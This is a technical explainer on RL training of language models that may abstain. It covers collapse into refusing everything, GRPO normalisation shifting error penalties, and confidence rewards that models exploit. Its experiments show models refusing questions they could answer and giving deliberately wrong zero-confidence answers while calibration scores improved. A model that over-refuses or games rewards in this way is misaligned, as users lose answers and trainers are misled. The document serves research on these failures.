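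For 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering was 1.000 before training. Within ten training steps, it had fallen to 0.008 or less in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. At several points in training, the team forced it to answer each of these questions 256 times, and on average it was right 94–97% of the time. In each run, accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the answering threshold at every check, even after allowing for sampling error.

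Three control runs used the same questions and random numbers, but the reward on the hard questions had no effect on the weights. The KL anchor still applied to those questions. The median probability on the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The model therefore stopped answering questions it knew because of the reward on questions it did not know.

In the formula, the factor σ′(v) is small when σ(v), the probability of answering, is near 0 or 1. This may explain why the easy questions did so little to slow the drift towards refusing. If the model answers an easy question with probability 0.999 and a hard one with probability 0.9, the factor is 90 times as large for the hard one. The easy question starts to counter the drift only after the model has become less likely to answer it.

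At the end of training, Che and colleagues measured the gradients on a fixed batch. The size of the reward gradient was 0, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact zero is partly due to sampling, since a group of only refusals gives no update even though the true gradient is very small but not zero.

The experiment confirms that both gradients vanish together, but it does not show that a different anchor would have prevented the collapse, because the team tried one only in simulation. There, an anchor on the distance between the weights, which lacks the factor σ′(v), restored almost all of the best possible coverage when the confidence signal was medium or strong, but none when the signal was weak.

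### One model that recovered

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B went differently. When it had the option to abstain, the starting model already declined about half of the questions it could answer. The median probability of answering fell close to zero within ten training steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the model began to answer again, and the median finished at 1.0. The average finished at only 0.65, so the model still refused many of the questions it could answer. In the control run, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 in ten steps and then to 1.

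The late recovery fits the prediction that the collapse is temporary, but one run can't show how long it usually lasts. None of the 1.5B models recovered within 8,000 steps. A trainer who saw the reward level off near zero would probably have stopped long before step 6,000.

### Limits, and why TruthRL did not collapse

The experiments used short questions and two models from the same family. Che and colleagues say that they built the mixtures to produce the effect. They did not test free-form refusals, in which a model may reason for several paragraphs before refusing. These refusals have no single decision point, and the reasoning could provide more information about the question than a first token can. The proofs assume that the gate and the content of the answers have separate parameters, so they do not cover ordinary language models, and the only evidence for those models comes from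 the experiments.

TruthRL used the same kind of reward and still answered three quarters of its questions. Che and colleagues offer two main explanations. TruthRL set λ = 1, and at that value group normalisation leaves the effective penalty unchanged. Its training questions also probably did not meet the first condition, because they came with retrieved documents, which make questions easier.

The published figures support the second explanation. Before training, the Llama model with retrieval got 48.8% of the CRAG test questions right and abstained on 7.7%. If it had answered every question, its accuracy would have been between 48.8% and 56.5%, and the threshold at λ = 1 is 50%. Answering everything would have lost it at most 0.02 points per question on average. In Che and colleagues' mixture, average accuracy was about 46% after they corrected for grading errors, so answering everything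 at λ = 4.5 lost about 2 points per question, about eighty times as much.

A low penalty does not remove the risk, however, and *KARL* reports a collapse at λ = 1. Che and colleagues also warn, correctly, that a rising reward is no evidence against a collapse. For TruthRL, the refusal rate is better evidence than the reward curve. After training, the model declined only 2.7% of school mathematics questions, whereas a collapsed model would have refused them all.

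### How common is a negative score?

To argue that the danger is widespread, Che and colleagues turn to a public benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index is

100 × (correct − wrong)/(all questions),

which is the error-penalised score at λ = 1 in points per hundred questions. Partly correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Che and colleagues conclude that at least 33 frontier models would begin to drift towards refusal if someone trained them with this score.

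The count was right at launch, but it no longer describes the leading models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, lists the top scores in October 2026 as 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The company has also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so models have improved more since 2025 than these scores show.

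The next table shows the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the results under a higher penalty. The first row uses the 2025 questions, and the other two use the 2026 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4.5 | λ at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | −104 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | −31 | 3.1 |
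| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 38 | 13 |

The two newer models get more than half of all questions right, so at λ = 1 they would earn points by answering everything, and the first condition fails on this test. At λ = 4.5, the penalty used in the experiments, the condition would hold for Claude Fable 5.1. Che and colleagues are therefore right that no single λ is safe for every model, although their count is out of date.

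A negative score is also weaker evidence of a coming collapse than the count suggests. The inference assumes that each model answers whenever its confidence exceeds some cut-off. Training then has the most effect on questions near the cut-off, where the model is undecided. If the model's answers lose points on average, those near the cut-off lose even more, so training first teaches the model to decline those questions. But a model that answers too readily should decline them. A negative score therefore predicts that the model will start to decline more questions, which happens both when a model is learning to abstain well and when it is on its way to refusing everything.

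### Reversing the KL divergence

The ordinary anchor measures how surprising the trained policy's replies are to the starting model. A model that always refuses gives replies that the starting model also gave now and then, so the penalty stays small. The reverse KL swaps the two roles and measures how surprising the starting model's replies are to the trained policy. If the starting model usually answered and the trained policy never does, the penalty grows without limit. (Names differ here. Che and colleagues call this version the reverse KL, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls it the forward KL and uses "reverse" for the ordinary anchor.)

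For the gate, the reverse KL pulls v upwards with a strength of

β × (σ(v₀) − σ(v)).

The reverse KL's pull has no shrinking factor. In the first example, it is 0.0087 when the model answers 1% of the time and 0.0088 when it answers 0.1% of the time, while the ordinary anchor's pull falls from 0.00065 to 0.00009. At 0.1%, the reverse KL's pull is stronger than the reward's push of 0.0031, so the probability of answering settles between those two rates, at about 0.3%.

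That is enough to keep some answers in the training data, but not enough to preserve useful coverage. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under this kind of anchor, the less rewarding options together keep a share of at most β divided by the gap in reward, times their original share. In the example, this limit is 0.01/3.125 × 0.88, again about 0.3%. To hold the share at 10%, β would have to be about 0.36, nine times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The anchor also applies equally to answers worth keeping and answers worth dropping.

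Che and colleagues say that reinforcement learning for language models does not use the reverse KL. This is true of the ordinary anchor in principle, but GRPO's implementation differs. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT estimated the divergence from the plain logarithm of the probability ratio, while *DeepSeekMath* uses the per-token formula described earlier. That formula averages to the ordinary KL divergence, but GRPO needs the gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating the formula on sampled tokens gives, on average, the gradient of the reverse KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that common GRPO implementations have this bias.

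The result matches the reverse KL exactly for a choice between answering and refusing at the first token, but it matches neither divergence exactly for a whole reply, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. GRPO with an anchor may therefore already have some of the reverse KL's protection, by accident. The runs of Che and colleagues do not test this, because they added the KL penalty to the reward, which gives the gradient of the ordinary KL. Dr. GRPO and DAPO have no anchor, so they lack this protection.

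The anchor's protection would in any case depend on luck once the model rarely answers, because GRPO applies the anchor only through the replies it samples. If the model answers once in 100,000 replies, the anchor does almost nothing for the other 99,999 and then multiplies the gradient of the one answer by about 880. The correction is right on average, but a run may end before that answer appears, and a trainer that caps the size of each update would lose most of the correction.

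Sampling from the starting model avoids this problem, because most of its replies are answers. *The Choice of Divergence* describes the reverse KL as making the policy keep rehearsing a set of the starting model's own replies. In the paper's experiments, using it raised both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Those experiments tested whether the policy kept a variety of solutions, though, and did not include a penalty for wrong answers or an option to abstain.

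## How group normalisation changes the penalty

The collapse experiments trained their language models with RLOO, which only subtracts a baseline from each reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can change the error penalty the trainer chose. The effect is clearest in a group with a single answer.

Suppose that seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong. The rewards are seven zeros and −λ, so their mean is −λ/8 and the wrong answer lies 7λ/8 below it. The standard deviation is √7 × λ/8. The wrong answer's advantage is therefore

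(−7λ/8)/(√7 × λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The penalty cancels out, so the advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 9. If the single answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65. A wrong answer is therefore penalised exactly as much as a correct one is rewarded, as it would be under an error-penalised score with λ = 1. For a group of G replies, the two advantages are ±√(G − 1).

When the model answers much less often than once per group, groups almost never contain more than one answer. With groups of eight and an answer rate of 1%, for example, 97% of the groups that contain any answer contain exactly one. The average push towards answering is then proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, where q is the probability that an answer to the question is correct. This is positive when q is above 0.5. Che and colleagues therefore say that the effective penalty is 1 and the answering threshold is 0.5, whatever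 λ the trainer chose.

The divisor, the group's standard deviation, is λ times as large when the single answer is wrong as when it is correct. Dividing by it therefore shrinks the penalty relative to the reward, whereas dividing every group by the same number would only rescale the updates. At λ = 4.5, subtracting the mean alone gives a correct answer +0.875 and a wrong one −3.94. If q is 0.7, these average −0.57, which pushes the model towards abstaining. After the division, the average is +1.06, which pushes it towards answering.

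Pan and colleagues add TIAR's term after normalisation to avoid a related side effect. *UCPO* (2026) calls the difficulty of adding a reward for uncertainty to GRPO the "Ternary Imbalance Problem".

### Questions between 50% and 82%

Under the metric with λ = 4.5, the model should answer a question only if its probability of being right, q, is above 0.82. If q is 0.7, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But once answers to a question are rare, GRPO pushes the model towards answering it whenever q is between 0.5 and 0.82.

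When answers are common and the group is large, the model instead learns to abstain, as intended. Nearly every group then has a similar mix of correct and wrong answers, so the standard deviation hardly varies from group to group, and dividing by it rescales the updates without reversing them.

The pushes cancel at an answer rate between the two regimes. Training raises the rate when it is below this point and lowers it when it is above, so the model settles there. The number of answers in a typical group determines which push is stronger, and a larger group contains the same number of answers at a lower answer rate. Che and colleagues show that, for large groups, the rate at which the model settles is inversely proportional to the group size G.

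The next table gives resting answer rates at λ = 4.5 for a model that can adjust each question separately. The rates are calculated by averaging GRPO's advantages over all possible groups, not measured in a training run. Under the metric, every entry should be zero.

| Chance of a correct answer | G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 72% | 6% | 1.4% |

A trainer who reduces the group size to save memory would therefore also make the model guess more often. With groups of eight, the distortion also occurs when answers are common. If a group has four abstentions and four answers to the 70% question, all four answers are correct 24% of the time, and their advantages add up to +4. Three are correct and one is wrong 41% of the time, for a total of −0.44. Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be +2 and −0.75. The division gives more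 weight to the all-correct group because its rewards have a smaller standard deviation. On a question with an 80% chance of a correct answer, training with groups of eight pushes the model towards answering, however often it already answers.

When the penalty is below 1, the model abstains too often instead. At λ = 1/3, the metric's threshold for answering is a 25% chance of being right, but once answers are rare, the model learns to abstain on questions it gets right between 25% and 50% of the time. The metric's threshold and the learned one agree only at λ = 1, the penalty used in TruthRL.

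Normalisation speeds up the drift towards refusing everything while groups still contain several answers, with the average loss shrinking like 1/t² instead of 1/t. Once answers are rare, it narrows the gap between the push towards refusing and the push towards answering. In the earlier example, the model was right 25% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 95% of the time on the rest, and the hard questions pushed towards refusing about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones pushed towards answering. With an effective penalty of 1, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.9, or about two to one. If average accuracy were above 50%, the overall push would be back towards answering. Che and colleagues say normalisation compounds the collapse, which is right about its speed and about the threshold, but on some mixtures of questions normalisation might also stop the collapse short of total refusal.

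### Slopes and group sizes

Che and colleagues tested these predictions on a gate with four adjustable numbers. Its input was a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the rewards came from answers they had generated and graded beforehand. This let them set the answer rate anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten and measure the push on the gate directly.

Without the division, the push should be proportional to the answer rate. Dividing should make it proportional to the square root of the answer rate instead, as long as groups contain several answers. On log-log axes, these relations are straight lines with slopes of 1 and 0.5.

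| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, mean subtraction only | 1 | 0.951 |
| Slope, group normalisation, answers common | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| Factor by which the change of regime moves when G goes from 64 to 256 | about 4 | 3.79 |
| Effect of λ on the push when answers are rare | none | none at any tested rate |

Normalisation removes much of the effect of λ even when answers are common. In a separate calculation for a question with q = 0.3, groups of 256 and an answer rate of 5%, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the unnormalised push 87 times as strong but only about doubles the normalised one.

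The measurements confirm the arithmetic on real questions, but they do not show that a language model trained with GRPO answers too many questions in the 50–82% range, because the team's full-model runs used RLOO. The closest evidence from full training comes from *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which studied a different reward, a bonus for diverse answers. The paper calculated that normalisation would shift the balance between two answers by up to 0.19, depending on the group size. Models with nine billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the calculated values at group sizes of four and eight.

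### What DAPO's filter leaves unchanged

When a model rarely answers, most groups contain only abstentions and provide no update. At an answer rate of 0.1%, this is true of 99.2% of groups of eight. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces such groups, but this may not restore the learning signal.

Che and colleagues prove that the filter doesn't change the expected push per rollout. In this example, the filter has to sample about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to find one with an answer. Without the filter, the same 1,000 rollouts would include one such group on average, and the other 124 would add zero. The total push is the same, but the filter applies it in fewer, larger steps. A collapse therefore looks faster when plotted against training steps but not against rollouts, and the threshold stays at 0.5.

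The team confirmed this by calculation to six significant figures but could not test it on its question pool, because so many groups had identical rewards that the sampler used up its budget at the first step. The result also concerns only averages, whereas *DAPO* justifies the filter on the grounds that batches with few usable groups are noisy. *DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance faster with the filter.

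*Learning from Hard Prompts* reaches a seemingly different conclusion, that on hard questions the filter amplifies the advantages of wrong replies more than those of correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and never abstains. In a group of eight, a wrong reply has a 30% chance of appearing alongside a correct one, so the filter discards 70% of wrong replies, all of which had an advantage of zero. This makes the average advantage of wrong replies 3.3 times as large in magnitude, but leaves their total per rollout unchanged. Correct replies nearly always appear alongside wrong ones, so the filter barely affects them.

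The proof covers a filter that discards groups with identical rewards. DAPO's published rule filters by correctness instead, which is worse when the model can abstain because it removes a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions but keeps a group with one correct answer and seven abstentions. When the model rarely answers, only correct answers would affect it, the effective penalty would be 0 instead of 1, and training would encourage the model to guess on any question it has some chance of getting right.

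### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort stated probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict inherently uncertain events. Each reply stated a probability, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reply gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected reward is highest when the reply states the true probability.

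In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO trained the model to give a probability of 99% for every category in which the event happened more than half the time and 1% for all the others. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory data to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

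| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division fixed the calibration without reducing accuracy. The comparison on gene data somewhat disadvantages GRPO, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the training step that suited the other methods, after GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall. The simulation doesn't have this problem, and GRPO's error there was the same with and without clipping, which rules out clipping as the cause.

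GRPO can reinforce an overconfident forecast through a mechanism similar to the one in the one-answer group. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two replies in a group of four say 70% and two say 90%. The 90% replies get a reward 0.25 higher than the others if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average their reward is 0.15 lower, so 70% is the better forecast. But when a group has two equally common rewards, normalisation turns the higher one into +1 and the lower one into −1, however far apart they are. The 90% replies therefore get +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, an average of +0.4, so GRPO reinforces them.

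Larger groups do not remove this bias, because a single outcome determines the rewards of the whole group. Che and colleagues expect the bias in a confidence reward to shrink in proportion to 1/G when replies are right or wrong independently. But if a model gives the same answer in every reply, the replies are all right or all wrong, so its confidence could drift towards the extremes as the forecasts did. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they calculated advantages for a reward based on squared error, but they did not train a model with that reward.

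### Whether to divide at all

The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation began with mathematics problems, where a reply is either right or wrong. Liu and colleagues call the extra weight this division gives to very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over a whole batch, which does not change the questions' relative weights. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation, because their method, Dr. GRPO, also removes the division by length.

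Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out what the division does to right-or-wrong rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability ρ, the division multiplies the update by 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%. With many samples and no clipping, GRPO then in effect maximises

2 arcsin(√ρ)

instead of ρ. This quantity always rises with ρ, so every problem still pushes the model towards solving it, and only the weights of the problems differ. With a third reward for abstaining, the division can reverse the direction of the push, a more serious fault than the one in the original complaint. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise singles out the division as the step that changes the objective.

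In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) makes the best case for normalising, arguing that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size to each question. Ge proves that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE without normalisation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalising per question beat both no normalisation and normalisation over all questions. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards differed most between questions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

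A trainer who has chosen λ with care should not divide by each group's standard deviation, because faster convergence is of little use if training converges to the wrong threshold. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation is a possible compromise. This keeps the size of the updates steady when λ changes, and the penalty still has its effect because one reply has little influence on the batch's standard deviation. But if the whole batch contained only one or two answers, the original problem would return.

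### Features of production training

The analysis by Che and colleagues leaves out sampling noise, clipping, the small constant in the divisor and the division by length. The constant should matter least. In the group with one wrong answer, the standard deviation is 0.33 at λ = 1, so adding 0.0001 to it would change the advantage by 0.03%.

If the trainer makes several updates per batch, clipping limits how much the probability of a rare answer can rise or fall in one round, but it does not restore λ's effect on the advantages.

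Reply length could matter much more. GRPO divides a reply's advantage among its tokens, including the token where the model commits to answering. If wrong answers are twice as long as correct ones, that token gets half as much weight in a wrong answer. When answers are rare, the effective penalty on the decision to answer would then fall from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. Nobody has measured this effect in a model that can abstain.

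## How a confidence score can reward wrong answers

Training can drift towards refusing everything because it can reinforce abstaining. A trainer can avoid this by making the model answer every question and state a confidence, its estimated probability of being correct. A program then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 would reach the user at λ = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, but not at λ = 9, where it is 0.9. Changing the threshold lets the same model serve users who weigh errors differently.

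This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so the trainer has to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. If the trainer balances the two rewards badly, the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose, because it can then be certain that its answer is wrong.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its stated confidences match its success rates. For example, 70% of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Answers are grouped by confidence into bins, usually ten, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, with 45 correct, and 40 answers at 0.4, with 18 correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4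 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidences are useful. A model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of (y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so a trainer who uses it as a reward adds a minus sign. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

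−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(p − c)² − p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero if the model states c = p and negative otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The log score, which gives ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper. Some other sensible-looking rewards are not proper. If the reward were −|c − y|, for example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would receive −0.42 on average at an honest confidence of 0.7, but −0.30 at a confidence of 1.

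### Why a deliberate mistake can score best

The second term of the formula, −p(1 − p), is a penalty for uncertainty. The model can't reduce it by stating a different confidence, but it can reduce it by changing p. The penalty is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives a reward of 0.

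Adding one point for each correct answer raises the honest model's expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.09 in the example. The deliberate mistake still earns 0, so answering honestly now earns more. But if the trainer also doubles the weight of the Brier score, perhaps to improve calibration, the honest model's expected reward falls to p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.12 in the example, and the deliberate mistake earns more again.

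| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.3 | Deliberate mistake at confidence 0 | Mistake pays better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 | p is below 1 |
| Correctness + Brier | +0.09 | 0 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0 | p is below 0.5 |
| Log score alone | −0.61 | 0 | p is below 1 |
| Correctness + log score | −0.31 | 0 | p is below about 0.65 |

This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains two correct answers and five wrong ones, all with a confidence of 0.3. The eighth rollout is a reply of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counts as wrong. The next table gives their advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

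| Reward | Correct, 0.3 | Wrong, 0.3 | "Unknown", 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.18 |
| Correctness + Brier | +0.44 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

Under the Brier score alone, the correct answers score worst, because a confidence of 0.3 is further from 1 than from 0, so training makes them less likely. With the doubled weight, the correct answers have the highest advantage, but "Unknown" also gains, and attempts as a whole lose. GRPO makes a similar update when abstaining is a separate action and a group's answers lose points on average.

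### RLCR

The reward with one point for correctness and a Brier weight of 1 comes from RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They proved that this reward encourages a model both to answer correctly and to state its true probability of being correct. They also trained models on rewards that allow the exploit. According to Tan and colleagues, however, *Beyond Binary Rewards* does not show concrete evidence of the exploit from training for correctness and calibration together on practical datasets.

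Rodriguez and Rohrbach, who object to scoring each confidence in isolation, use RLCR as a baseline. In their mathematics runs, it still did better than a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was 73.1% against 70.3%, and AURC, where lower is better, was 19.3% against 31.0%. On benchmarks from other subjects, accuracy was also higher, at 56.6% against 49.5%.

### A test for the exploit

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with probability p of being right expects

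V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

The exploit exists if V falls anywhere as p rises, because a model in that range could increase its expected reward by answering correctly less often. The slope of V is f(p) − g(p). A small rise in p replaces some wrong answers with correct ones, and each replacement gains the difference between the two rewards. The rise also shifts the honest confidence, but under a proper scoring rule a small shift away from the best confidence has no first-order effect on the expected reward.

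Under a proper scoring rule, f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises, so the gap between them is smallest at the bottom of the scale. It is therefore enough to check a single point. A proper scheme is safe if a correct answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at the lowest confidence:

f(0) ≥ g(0).

The theorem states that a reward is proper when its slopes satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c and this common value is never positive. If the value is always negative, only honest confidence reports maximise the expected reward. If it is always zero, as under a reward for correctness alone, honest and dishonest reports earn the same expected reward.

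If correctness earns one point and the Brier score has weight k, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. The log score fails at every weight, because ln c, and with it the reward for a correct answer, falls without limit as the confidence c approaches 0. A trainer can solve this by not letting the model state extremely low confidences. Tan and colleagues also tried a log score with a weight of about 0.19, which is exploitable only below a confidence of 1/203. Their models could not exploit it, because the lowest confidence they could state was 1/202.

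A failed test does not show how far the exploit extends. With a Brier weight of 2, the slope of V is 4p − 1, so V falls until p reaches 0.25, then rises, and returns to zero at p = 0.5. A model that is right 40% of the time would earn more by improving slightly, but even more by getting every answer wrong, because V is zero at p = 0.

The difference matters for a variant that Tan and colleagues suggest for applications where a model should abstain rather than speculate. They subtract f(t) from f and g(t) from g, and describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better. For RLCR's reward with t = 0.25, an honest attempt is worth (p − 0.25)² and giving up is worth 0.0625. Giving up therefore earns a higher reward than an honest attempt until p reaches 0.5, twice the intended threshold.

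### One reward for every error penalty

Tan and colleagues prove that every safe confidence reward is a weighted combination of error-penalised scores at different answering thresholds, plus constants. A stated confidence of 0.8 counts as answering at every threshold below 0.8 and abstaining at every threshold above it.

RLCR's reward can be derived from the version of the score that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, a correct answer with confidence c scores c + (1 − c²)/2 and a wrong one scores (1 − c²)/2. Both equal half of RLCR's reward plus one half. For example, a correct answer with c = 0.8 has an average score of 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. RLCR gives it 0.96, and 0.96/2 + 0.5 = 0.98. RLCR therefore trains a model for every error penalty at once, even though the model has no explicit option to abstain.

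Other weightings suit other users. If the trainer averages the error-penalised score over all thresholds, a correct answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.055, and stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032. Under RLCR, either misstatement lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

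The choice of reward had the expected effect in training. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was overconfident by an average of 31.7 percentage points after training for correctness alone, 2.4 points after training with RLCR's reward, and 0.5 points after training with the harsher reward.

### Excellent calibration and no correct answers

Tan and colleagues also trained models on unsafe rewards to see whether the exploit would appear. Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100. Each training batch had 64 questions, with eight rollouts per question. They mostly used Dr. GRPO and never divided by the standard deviation, because doing so makes models overconfident.

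They used four datasets. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten text sources, two of which are relevant. DeepMath-103K contains difficult mathematics problems. For HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two sources from each question, leaving some questions with both relevant sources, some with one, and some with none. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on each dataset.

| Reward | BigMath | HotpotQA | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified |
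|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | 65.0% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 67.1% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 28.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 63.4% | 64.7% | 0.00% | 9.5% |
| Brier score alone | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Log score alone | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

On every dataset, the model stopped giving correct answers when it was trained without a reward for correctness. The larger Qwen3-4B did the same on HotpotQA-Modified. It had an accuracy of 0.0006 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0053 after training on the log score, and an accuracy of 0.0100 and an ECE of 0.0071 after training on the Brier score. With RLCR's reward, the same model had an accuracy of 0.417 but a higher ECE of 0.152, so anyone who chose between these models by ECE would pick one that is almost always wrong.

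A model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 would produce these tiny errors. The software converts the 0 into 0.5/101, or about 0.005, to keep the log score finite, so the model's ECE is also about 0.005, very close to the figure for the log score.

The two mixed rewards that fail the test did little damage on BigMath and HotpotQA but a lot on the other two datasets. This may be because the model could reach about two thirds accuracy on the first pair when trained for correctness alone, but only about 42% on the second. With a Brier weight of 2, an honest attempt earns more than giving up only if its chance of success is above half, and most attempts on the second pair would have had a lower chance. The collapse into refusal similarly requires that answering everything loses points. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and the accuracy difference doesn't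 explain why the model kept trying on the hard third of BigMath, where its accuracy was 31.9% with the doubled Brier weight.

### Giving up on selected questions

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model gave up mainly on questions that were difficult for it. This failure is less obvious than getting every answer wrong. The table splits accuracy by the number of relevant sources left in the prompt.

| Model and reward | Both sources | One source | No source |
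|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 66.6% | 43.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness + 2 × Brier | 64.9% | 32.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness + log score | 62.8% | 26.3% | 10.5% |

With the doubled Brier weight, Qwen3-4B lost 3% of its correct answers on the questions with both sources and 35% on those with neither. The log score makes giving up the better-rewarded choice on more questions, and it did more damage in every group. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that a trainer might never notice such a loss if overall accuracy rose during training.

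The usual measures of confidence improve, which makes the problem harder to see. The next table shows these measures for Qwen2.5-3B on all of HotpotQA-Modified. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.529 | −0.128 |
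| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.417 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.747 | 0.213 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.286 | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.890 | 0.168 |
| Correctness + log score | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.968 | 0.054 |

From the second row down, all three confidence measures improve as accuracy falls. A deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and easy to tell from a correct answer. The last column, which equals the average RLCR reward, ranks the models correctly because it counts correct answers too.

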